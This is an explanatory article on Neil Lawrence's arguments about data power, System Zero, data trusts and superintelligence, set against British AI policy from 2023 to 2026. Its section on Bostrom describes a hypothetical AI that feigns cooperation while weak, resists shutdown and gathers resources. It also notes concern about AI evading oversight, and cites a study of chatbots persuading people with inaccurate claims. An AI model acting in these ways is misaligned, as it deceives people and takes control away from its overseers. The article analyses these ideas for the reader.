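# Neil Lawrence on data, power and existential risk in British AI policy

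## Who is Neil Lawrence, and what was the British argument over AI risk about?

Neil Lawrence is a British computer scientist and the first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. He has advised the UK government on data and AI. Since 2015 he has publicly argued that policymakers should give more attention to a few companies' control of data and software than to the risk of AI ending humanity. In 2023 the government put much of its effort into that risk, which he thought overrated. It set up a team to study the most dangerous abilities of the newest AI systems and invited other governments to a summit about them at Bletchley Park.

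### Career

Lawrence came to computing from engineering. He writes on his website that he studied mechanical engineering at Southampton, worked on oil rigs in the North Sea, and then took a doctorate at Cambridge in 2000. He spent a year at Microsoft Research and held posts at Sheffield and Manchester before returning to Sheffield in 2010 to a chair in neuroscience and computer science.

His subject, machine learning, is the branch of AI that builds systems from large sets of examples instead of hand-written rules. Programmers choose a flexible mathematical model, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples. Nearly everything now called AI works this way, including chatbots. The examples matter as much as the code, so whoever holds the data has considerable influence over what anyone can build.

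Much of his own research dealt with the opposite situation, in which examples are few. A Gaussian process, the tool he is best known for, is a probability distribution over possible curves. Each new data point shifts weight towards the curves that pass near it, and every prediction comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, stacked these processes in layers, with the output of one serving as the input of the next. They could not calculate exactly how probable the data were under such a stack, so they derived a lower bound on that probability and used it to choose the number of layers. The bound justified five layers even with only 150 images of digits to learn from, at a time when researchers usually trained deep models on large data sets. Lawrence was also programme chair of NIPS, the field's main conference, in 2014 and general chair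 in 2015. He is a specialist who has doubts about superintelligence, but specialists of equal or greater standing have come to the opposite view.

In 2016 he joined Amazon as its Director of Machine Learning, and over the next three years he applied machine learning to drone delivery, the Alexa voice assistant and the company's supply chain. According to his biography, engineers build machine learning components into much larger software systems with no standard way to declare them, so a change to one part can have consequences elsewhere that no one understands at the time. At Cambridge he has worked on ways of designing and monitoring software to catch these effects. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning* also traces his interest in deployed systems to his work with Data Science Africa, a network of researchers who tackle local problems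 from gathering the data to delivering the finished service. CSaP, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, dates his appointment as DeepMind Professor to September 2019. He also leads ai@cam, the university's AI programme.

Lawrence was criticising a policy community to which he belonged through his advisory roles in government. When he lectured at the University of Oxford in May 2023, his host introduced him as interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and a member of the AI Council. Ministers had set up the Centre in 2018 to promote responsible uses of AI in the public and private sectors. The Council was a group of outside experts who advised ministers on AI. Lawrence has also advised the Competition and Markets Authority, and he now chairs the technology working group of a national commission on AI in healthcare for the medicines regulator, the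 MHRA.

Lawrence (2024) sets out his general view of AI in *The Atomic Human*, a book for lay readers. The title comes from the ancient Greek idea that anyone who keeps cutting matter will reach a piece that no one can cut. By analogy, machines slice away one human ability after another, leaving a core that they cannot replace. He suggests that fears of an artificial intelligence displacing people from the centre of the world may be misplaced.

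### Interests a reader should know of

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, funded Lawrence's chair with a gift to the university. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis welcomed the appointment and, according to Queens' College's *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*, also supported the college fellowship that goes with the post. The gift seems unlikely to explain Lawrence's position, since he criticises the power of companies such as Google, and Hassabis signed the 2023 warning about extinction that Lawrence thought misdirected. Lawrence also criticises the hold that Amazon, his former employer, has on data. His years there gave him first-hand knowledge of how such a company uses machine learning.

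Lawrence's more direct commercial interest is recent. He is co-founder and chief scientist of Trent AI, a London company founded in 2025 that sells security software for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It raised $13 million in its first funding round, and Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup* (2026) lists executives at OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among the participants. The product looks for flaws in a customer's agents, ranks them by severity and suggests repairs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026). One such flaw would be access to a sensitive database that an agent does not need for its job. Lawrence therefore stands to gain when businesses worry about the faults of today's AI. This is relevant to his current comments on AI security,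 but he had made his main arguments years before the company existed.

### The danger that Bostrom described

Three terms recur in the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Existential risk, as applied to AI, is the risk that advanced AI kills all humans or leaves them alive but permanently without control of their future.

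The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for this risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, so a system could be extremely good at achieving an end that is trivial or harmful. Bostrom then observed that very different ends call for many of the same means. A system with almost any long-term goal will do better at it if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it has more computing power, money and materials. If such a system became far more capable than people, perhaps quickly because it could improve its own design, it could pursue those means against human resistance. While it was weak, it might behave well because cooperation served its goal, then stop cooperating once it no longer needed to. His best-known illustration is a machine with the goal of making paperclips, which turns the Earth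 and everyone on it into paperclips or the means of making them. The machine does not hate anyone, and it need not be conscious or feel anything. The argument requires only that a system be very capable, that it pursue a goal, and that its designers have failed to give it the goal they wanted. Critics can dispute any of those steps, or the assumption that one system could become so much more capable, but arguing that machines lack feelings does not weaken Bostrom's case.

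### British policy from 2023 to 2026

For years British officials had treated this danger as remote. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and focused on bias, privacy and the dominance of a few large technology companies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, find the same preference for immediate problems in most of the policy papers that followed, although the 2021 National AI Strategy did propose some work on catastrophic risks. All three wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that favours a new regulator for the most advanced AI, but the policy record they describe is public. In that record, Lawrence's concern about corporate power was close to the official view before 2023.

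The White Paper of 29 March 2023 continued the older approach. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. They proposed no new regulator or AI law. The plan suited tools with a specific use, because the equality regulator could look at software that sifts job applications and the medicines regulator at software that reads scans. It was less suited to frontier models, since one model can write code, give medical advice and help a hacker, and no single regulator oversaw the company that trained it.

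ChatGPT had appeared four months earlier, and opinion was changing quickly. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument, probability or date, but the signatures showed that the worry had spread well beyond philosophers, and that the people building the systems shared it or were at least willing to sign.

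By then the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind such chatbots. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned that spring against a race to "God-like AI". The group took the name Frontier AI Taskforce in September and recruited researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

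Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged bias and threats to privacy but focused mainly on frontier models and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. Several leading companies also voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. At the summit Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a permanent successor to the Taskforce. In February 2025 the Labour government that had replaced his renamed it the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security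 and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In 2024 Labour promised to place binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The Institute, which is not a regulator, depends on the companies' goodwill for access to new models and cannot make them report an incident or hold back a release. The committee listed ten such gaps and called for legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

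Ministers have sent mixed signals. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Within weeks he told the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model in the country. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the claim to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating it. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is much weaker than a prohibition. British copyright law also does little about a model that a company trains in California and sells in London.

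The nearest thing to legislation is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, the government said it would look at the reporting of serious AI incidents and the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight. It tabled the amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it far more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Its effect will depend on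 the secondary legislation. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

A general law on frontier AI looks unlikely in the near term. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government wants international agreement first and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get it. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new law and compulsory testing before release. He told the BBC that Britain might otherwise lose access to the frontier models, as quoted in Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for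 AI sold in Britain. Reynolds was talking about frontier risk, but Lawrence had been writing for years about the same obstacle, a government that depends on a few foreign companies and hesitates to regulate them.

In October 2026, Breese found legislators still torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already does, much as they had been in 2023. Lawrence and those who feared extinction disagreed about whether the real danger was machines that escape human control or companies that already have more power over people than governments can check. They also disagreed about which of these should get the limited time, money and expertise governments have for AI.

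## What is System Zero, and why does he fear it more than superintelligence?

System Zero is Lawrence's name for non-sentient, data-driven systems that steer people through their subconscious preferences. The usual example is the software that picks the next advert, video or news story on a phone. According to the lecture notes *The New World*, Lawrence wrote a blog post about it in 2015. He set out the full argument in *Living Together* (2017), which concludes that people should fear non-sentient intelligence rather than sentient intelligence. His argument starts from the gap between how much people think and how little of it they can tell each other.

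### The embodiment factor

Lawrence treats intelligence as a property of actions. If two agents have the same goal and the same information, the more intelligent one reaches the goal with fewer resources, such as energy. To choose well, an agent has to predict what will happen, which takes computing power. It also helps to know what others have learned and what they intend, which takes communication. His embodiment factor is the ratio of the two:

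embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

A desktop computer in 2017 ran at about 10 gigaflops, or 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations a second, and could send about a gigabit, or 10⁹ bits, a second. That is about 10 operations for each bit sent. A person who is talking or reading handles at most about 60 bits a second, which Lawrence rounds up to 100. He estimates that the brain runs at an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is 10¹⁶ operations for each bit. If each operation produces one bit, a person would need about 300 million years to communicate one second's work, compared with ten seconds for the computer.

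The brain figure is very rough. Nobody has measured how much a brain computes, so Lawrence used an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate one, which is a different quantity, and put a question mark beside it. His later versions vary. *Mind and Machine Intelligence* gives a couple of minutes for the computer and 15 billion years for the human, while the slides for *Understanding ourselves in the age of AI* (2026) give 20 minutes and 5 billion years. In *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (2026), a talk in Cambridge, he put the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even at the bottom of that range, where the human factor drops to 10¹³, it is still a trillion times the desktop's.

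Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels, because people can think much faster than they can communicate. He compares a computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine but suitable tyres. He thinks much of human culture comes from coping with our limited ability to communicate. People carry models of one another in their heads and use them to fill in what they cannot say. In his example, a woman whose mother is gravely ill sits silent on the sofa, hears her partner boil the kettle for her favourite drink, and understands that he knows. Two computers would not need to infer anything this way, because one could copy its state to the other.

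### How System Zero works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Lawrence more crudely equates them with the subconscious and the conscious mind. He also borrows Jonathan Haidt's picture of a rider on an elephant. The rider, System 2, plans the day and believes it is in charge, but the elephant, System 1, can wander into the forest whenever it likes. Lawrence places System Zero underneath the elephant.

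System Zero works as a loop. A company records what its users see and what they do next. An algorithm uses those records to build a model that predicts how each person will respond to whatever might appear on the screen. The model doesn't need to account for anyone's motives, because people are very predictable when there is enough data. The company then tests variations of what it shows on millions of users to find which versions get people to click an advert, add a friend or open an article. It keeps the versions that work, and the users' responses become data for the next round.

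People in a hurry tend to choose friends and articles that agree with them, even if on reflection they would like to be less prejudiced. A system that learns from their clicks gives them more of the same, and they end up in communities where false stories go unchallenged, even if nobody planned it. Lawrence links this to the embodiment factor through privacy. People can disclose so little of what they think that some of their motives stay private, and he believes their freedom of action depends on this. A company that infers motives from behaviour bypasses this protection.

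In AI safety, a system is "aligned" if it pursues the goals people intended. Lawrence says System Zero is already "aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to". The distinction is useful, but hard to turn into a rule for companies. A company can at least observe what its users click on. To serve their aspirations, it would have to decide what those were, and it might gain more power over its users in the process.

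He proposed three remedies in 2017. The public should learn how closely privacy is tied to freedom. Researchers should study people's cognitive biases so that designers can build machines that allow for them instead of exploiting them. And machines should acquire what he calls a sentient aspect, meaning enough self-awareness to explain and justify their decisions in terms people understand. None of these remedies changes who holds the data. His later proposal for data trusts addresses that.

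### Language models as human-analogue machines

Chatbots do not fit this picture well. The systems of 2017 worked below conscious attention and had no way to discuss what they were doing. People talk to a chatbot deliberately. Lawrence calls the new kind a "human-analogue machine", which he defines in *What is the Future for Probability in the Era of Generative AI?* as one with a feature space analogous to the one the brain uses to reason. A feature space is an internal map on which things with related meanings lie close together. Because the machine's map resembles ours, the machine can process the ambiguity of ordinary speech.

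This goes some way towards his third remedy. A doctor or civil servant could question such a machine about a complicated computer system and get an answer in words instead of a table of probabilities. Lawrence warns of the danger of "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for machines that pass as human. A fluent explanation may also misrepresent how a system reached its decision, so the remedy depends on how well someone can check the explanation.

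In *Achievement and the Atomic Human*, a talk from January 2025, Lawrence added a slower danger. People who rely on satellite navigation may lose the ability to find their way, and people who rely on human-analogue machines might similarly lose the ability to manage their own affairs while believing they still do so. This is close to what writers on existential risk call gradual disempowerment. Lawrence's concern has thus shifted from a machine that people do not notice to one they trust too much, and these two concerns require different evidence.

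### Do feeds and chatbots change what people think?

The largest test of feeds took place during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta and recruited more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users. For three months, about half of them, chosen at random, saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm ranks posts by predicted interest. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. In a companion experiment, they removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced how much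 political news people saw and how much they knew about the news, but again did not detectably change their opinions.

So the ranking strongly affected people's attention but had no visible effect on their beliefs. This is limited evidence against the more alarming reading of System Zero. Three months is short compared with the years Lawrence has in mind, and each participant's friends kept the ordinary feed. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed differed somewhat from its usual form. A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

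For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that changed only the order of posts on X. They tested it, without the company's help, on 1,256 volunteers over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. Some participants saw fewer of these posts, others saw more, and control groups saw their feeds unchanged. On a scale of 0 to 100, feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points among participants who saw fewer and cooled by about two among those who saw more. The researchers compare a shift of that size to roughly three years of change in the American population. The effect is small for any one person, and ten days cannot show whether it lasts. But a company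 can apply the same change to all its users at once, and most would have no way of knowing.

Neither experiment tests whether feeds give people what they want at the expense of what they aspire to. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm favoured angry posts and attacks on political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it had chosen. This supports Lawrence's distinction, at least for politics on one platform.

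The main study of persuasion by chatbots is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute. In it, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 British adults. The researchers compared people's agreement with each position after a conversation with that of a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points, and nearly a third of its factual claims were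 inaccurate.

These results support only part of Lawrence's theory. Chatbots can change opinions, and did so more than any of the feed experiments, but they do it by giving people many claims to consider consciously. Personal data, which System Zero relies on, made little difference. The persuasive power lay mostly with whoever trained and instructed the model, which supports his concern about a few companies more than his account of how they influence people. The participants had also agreed to argue with a machine, so persuasion in daily life may be weaker.

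### Sentience and bandwidth

Even with evidence that System Zero does harm, Lawrence needs a separate argument to show that superintelligence is a lesser danger, and the one in *Living Together* is weak. He describes the fear of superintelligence as fear of a sentient entity whose goals differ from ours, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and replies that a machine can do damage without being sentient. Bostrom would agree, since his argument depends only on a machine being capable and having a badly chosen goal.

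The two positions are closer than Lawrence suggests. A feed that maximises clicks because its designers could not specify what users value is a mild case of the failure Bostrom describes. Unlike today's feed, Bostrom's machine would act to stop its owner from switching it off, though whether it could succeed would depend on how capable it became.

Geoffrey Hinton drew the opposite lesson from Lawrence's bandwidth comparison. In lectures in 2023, soon after leaving Google, he pointed out that developers can run thousands of identical copies of a model on different machines. Each copy learns from different data, and the copies then pool what they learned by averaging the changes to their internal numbers. For a model with a trillion such numbers, each exchange carries trillions of bits. A human teacher passes on perhaps a hundred bits in a sentence, and the pupil has to work out the rest. Hinton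 had once assumed that making computers more like brains would make them better. He came to think that digital intelligence might already be superior, because everything one copy learns becomes available to all of them.

Lawrence accepts the premise. The University of Cambridge's summary of one of his talks, *Community Insights*, describes machines as integrated with each other but isolated from the world, and people as the reverse. For him this makes machines different in kind from us and so a poor substitute. But a rival need not resemble the people it outcompetes, and he wrote in 2017 that efficient communication was already letting machines overtake people at many tasks. He also thought then that machines had far less computing power than a brain, but that has changed. A single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision AI developers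 use, which matches the low end of his range for the brain, and developers link tens of thousands of these chips. Machines still communicate efficiently and now have much more computing power, which favours Hinton's reading.

### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Lawrence's recent argument appeals to physics. In the blog post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (November 2025), he imagines the carmakers of 1925 competing to build a car that needs no fuel, and asks whether Meta's billions for superintelligence are the modern equivalent. In a footnote, he limits the argument to a "superintelligence singularity", a runaway process in which AI keeps making itself more intelligent.

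The physics comes from a thought experiment about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones without doing any work. The sorting creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine. That would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system never falls. One resolution is that the demon must eventually clear its memory. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* log 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. On this view, intelligence requires a minimum amount of energy that no engineer can eliminate.

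Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, tries to derive such limits from information alone. He considers a set of variables that no outsider can observe, and assumes that their separate uncertainties always add up to the same total, *C*. That total splits into *H*, the uncertainty about all the variables together, and *I*, the amount by which they are correlated, so that *I* + *H* = *C*. For example, suppose two coins always land the same way up. Each coin alone has one bit of uncertainty, so *C* is 2. The pair also has only one bit, because the result of one coin determines the other, so *H* is 1 and *I* is 1. If the coins become independent, *H* rises to 2 and *I* falls to 0. Lawrence assumes that the system increases *H* as fast as the rule allows. For very large systems that meet certain conditions, he shows that the rule acts like the conservation of energy, and he recovers Landauer's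 principle from it.

That result about information and heat is interesting, but Landauer published his principle in 1961, and deriving it another way does not set a new limit on intelligence. Lawrence is frank about how unfinished the work is. In the November post, he wrote that he had probably misunderstood many things and made clumsy mathematical errors. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), he asked whether his ideas might lead to a theorem that all-knowing intelligences are impossible, and answered "I don't know". He has also changed the foundations of the work. In *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026), he found that ordinary entropy rules out the starting point he wanted, in which there is no uncertainty about the whole but some about each part, so he switched to the version of entropy used in quantum mechanics. In October, in *Information and Intelligence* (2026),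 he told a student society that if the rule about the constant total is flawed, everything else he has done collapses.

Lawrence was less careful in his Cambridge talk in March 2026, where he said superintelligence "violates fundamental physical law" because no system can learn infinitely fast, store unlimited data, compute without energy or run at perfect efficiency. These limits are real, and they rule out an infinite intelligence. But Bostrom's argument requires only a machine far more intelligent than humans, and human brains are subject to the same limits.

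By Lawrence's own figures, the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. He calculates that 10¹⁵ operations a second for a year would take at least about 100 joules, the Landauer minimum if each operation erases one bit. A brain uses about 6 × 10⁸ joules in that time, millions of times more. With his higher estimate of what the brain computes, the gap is still several thousandfold. Real operations erase more than one bit, which narrows the gap, but a machine can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. The Cramér–Rao bound, his limit on learning, sets a minimum error for estimates from a given amount of data, but more data lowers that minimum. Self-improvement would have to stop somewhere, but these bounds don't put that point near human ability.

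Another of his objections would apply to finite machines. In *AGI*, a podcast interview with John Koetsier, Lawrence said that artificial general intelligence makes as little sense as an "artificial general vehicle". A bicycle, a truck and a spy plane each suit a different purpose, and a gain in one quality means a loss in another. He argued that intelligence involves similar trade-offs, such as between planning and improvising, so no single kind is best at everything. This is a good reason to distrust a single scale of intelligence. But different kinds of machine intelligence could be used together, as a company can use a fleet of different vehicles, and a machine could be worse than people at some things and still outmatch them at the ones that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion.

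## Why does he call control of data feudal, and could data trusts change it?

Lawrence calls control of data feudal because people depend on companies and governments that hold information about them but do not answer to them. He made the comparison in columns for the Guardian in 2015 and 2016, and proposed the data trust as a remedy. In a data trust, trustees manage pooled data on behalf of the people it concerns and owe them a duty of care. A decade later, Britain has a handful of small data trust projects, and its law still does not clearly allow trustees to use the rights they would need.

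### The information barons

In March 2015, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were among those calling for regulation of AI research. Lawrence replied in *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (2015) that he worried less about the machines than about "the humans with enhanced powers of data access". He developed the point later that year in *The information barons threaten our autonomy and our privacy*, after data breaches at the phone companies Carphone Warehouse and TalkTalk. He wrote that a medieval lord had a duty to protect his serfs, just as a company has a legal duty to keep its customers' data safe. But each company interprets that duty for itself, and customers may only learn of a failure when money is missing from their bank accounts.

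He also considered the opposite arrangement, with all data open to everyone, like a village common. This works for Wikipedia and the human genome, but he thought it would be catastrophic for personal records, because anyone could combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. More detail makes a person easier to predict and steer, which is the worry behind System Zero. He wanted individuals to control the rights to their own information.

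The feudal comparison fits less well where people can leave, since serfs could not leave the land. TalkTalk customers, for example, can switch to another phone company. But people cannot leave a credit reference agency, which keeps a file on them even if they have never dealt with it, and few patients can choose a hospital by its data policy.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Lawrence's next example was the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs hospitals and is unrelated to data trusts. In July 2015, its clinicians approached DeepMind about developing software with patient data. Powles and Hodson (2017) reconstructed the deal from its contracts in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*. The deal produced Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when a blood test points to acute kidney injury, a condition linked to 40,000 deaths a year in Britain.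 The app applied a formula that the NHS had already published, and it used no machine learning.

The hospitals sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million people, not just kidney patients, covering every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years. Nobody asked the patients or told them. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning the scale of the transfer, which *New Scientist* revealed in April. The eight-page agreement also allowed Google to build diagnostic tools for other illnesses, although the company said it would not do everything the agreement permitted.

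The Royal Free and DeepMind argued that the transfer counted as "direct care". Under British rules, patients who accept treatment implicitly consent to let the people treating them see the relevant records. But by the Royal Free's own figure, the condition affects little more than one in six in-patients. Powles and Hodson concluded that as many as five-sixths of the patients might have had no direct care relationship with DeepMind, though they called the number very uncertain.

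In *Google's NHS deal does not bode well for the future of data-sharing* (May 2016), Lawrence objected mainly to the secrecy. He wanted patient data for his own research and welcomed companies' interest in it. But a company can cite privacy to keep outsiders away from the data, and then nobody can check its claims about its product. He asked readers to imagine drug trials conducted in private with no independent verification.

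The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ruled against the Royal Free in July 2017. In *Royal Free - Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law*, it said that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. It told the hospital trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The law firm A&O Shearman reported in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that the ICO did not fine the trust, which could keep using Streams while it made the changes. DeepMind replied in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day. It also admitted that it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians, when it should have been accountable to patients and the public.

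The ruling complicates Lawrence's picture of information barons because legal control of the data lay with a public hospital, the Royal Free. The Commissioner found that the hospital was the data controller, the body that decides how and why to use data, and that DeepMind only processed the data on its behalf. But the hospital had signed terms much broader than a kidney app required, and nobody in the negotiation represented the patients alone.

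Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). *Misuse of private information* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) explains that everyone in this kind of case must have the same interest, so the judges tested the weakest claim that any member of the group might have. They imagined someone who had been to hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and had posted about it on social media. Such a person might have no reasonable expectation of privacy, so the claim failed for everyone.

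That shows how hard it is for a large group to enforce privacy rights after the event, not that the transfer was lawful. Trustees who had agreed terms with DeepMind beforehand could have sued for breach of contract without having to prove how private each patient's record was.

### How a data trust would work

Lawrence proposed such trustees in June 2016, in *Data trusts could allay our privacy fears*. He modelled them on freehold land societies. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men who owned freehold land, but many could not afford any. The societies bought large tracts and divided them among their members, who could then vote.

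To form a data trust, people would pool their data or their legal rights over it. The trust's constitution would set the conditions for sharing. It might, for example, let universities use members' records for medical research but ban their use in advertising. Trustees would bargain with the hospitals and companies that want the data. They would owe a duty of care to the members and could not have a conflicting aim, such as making a profit or furthering a research career. If a company broke the terms, the trustees would withdraw the data. There would have to be several trusts, so that members who disliked their trust's policy could move to another. In the Royal Free case, trustees might have released the blood tests needed for the app, refused the rest and insisted on publishing the contract.

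Lawrence worked out the details with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix. Their paper *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) describes a power asymmetry between organisations that have gathered data from many people and the people themselves, who lack the time and expertise to check what happens to it. Delacroix and Lawrence replaced the duty of care with a stricter fiduciary duty of undivided loyalty to the members. Trustees may take a fee but may not profit from the trust. If a member sues, the trustees must show that they acted loyally and prudently, and a court can enforce the terms.

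The American scholar Jack Balkin had suggested placing fiduciary duties on technology companies themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot be wholly loyal to its users while it owes its shareholders a profit from those users' data.

They also had to answer a 2019 legal report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, that concluded data cannot be property and so cannot form the basis of a trust. They argue that a trust holds rights, which need not be rights over a physical thing. When a trustee looks after a bank account, for instance, the trust holds a right to payment from the bank. A data trust could similarly hold a person's rights to obtain a copy of their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased.

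Whether people can hand those rights to someone else is less clear. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that Britain has kept in its own version, expressly lets people authorise certain non-profit bodies to complain or go to court for them. It does not expressly let them do the same for access, portability (moving data between services) or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence accepted that legislators would have to change this.

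The government had meanwhile adopted the same name for a looser arrangement. In 2017 Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed Britain's AI industry for ministers and recommended "data trusts" to help organisations that hold data share it with organisations developing AI. A data trust in their sense was a repeatable set of terms and procedures for the two organisations. It could make sharing safer and cheaper, but it did not require trustees loyal to the people the data described, so it would not have given the Royal Free's patients a representative.

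### Pilots and policy

The ODI followed the looser idea when it worked with the government in 2018 and 2019 on three pilots on sharing data about the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and parking and heating in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots produced designs and lessons, but no working trust. The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which Lawrence and Delacroix helped to lead, kept to the stricter model, in which trustees make decisions for people who have pooled their rights. It supported pilots for GP records, for families in a Scottish birth study and for residents of Brixham, a town in Devon.

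For *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), the Aapti Institute and the ODI surveyed 45 people who ran or worked on such projects around the world. Many projects did some of what a data trust should do, but doing all of it was still difficult. The respondents were optimistic about data trusts, which might be expected of people who work on them. Lawrence co-led the wider project for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

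Progress since then has been slow. The UK government's consultation *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (June 2026) gave three examples of data trusts. Brixham "intends to manage" residents' data rights. The University of Southampton is still developing the Roberta Data Trust, for people who have experienced pregnancy loss. Only Worker Info Exchange appears to be in regular operation. It requests data from companies on behalf of gig workers, who can use the data to challenge automated decisions.

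A data trust is one kind of data intermediary, which is any organisation that stands between people and data users to manage access. The consultation agrees with Lawrence that there is "a clear power imbalance" between individuals and the organisations that hold their data. It also confirms that the legal gap from 2019 remains. The law does not forbid people to delegate their rights of access, portability and erasure, but does not expressly allow it either, as the UK government had explained in a 2025 call for evidence. Companies cite this uncertainty when they reject an intermediary's request.

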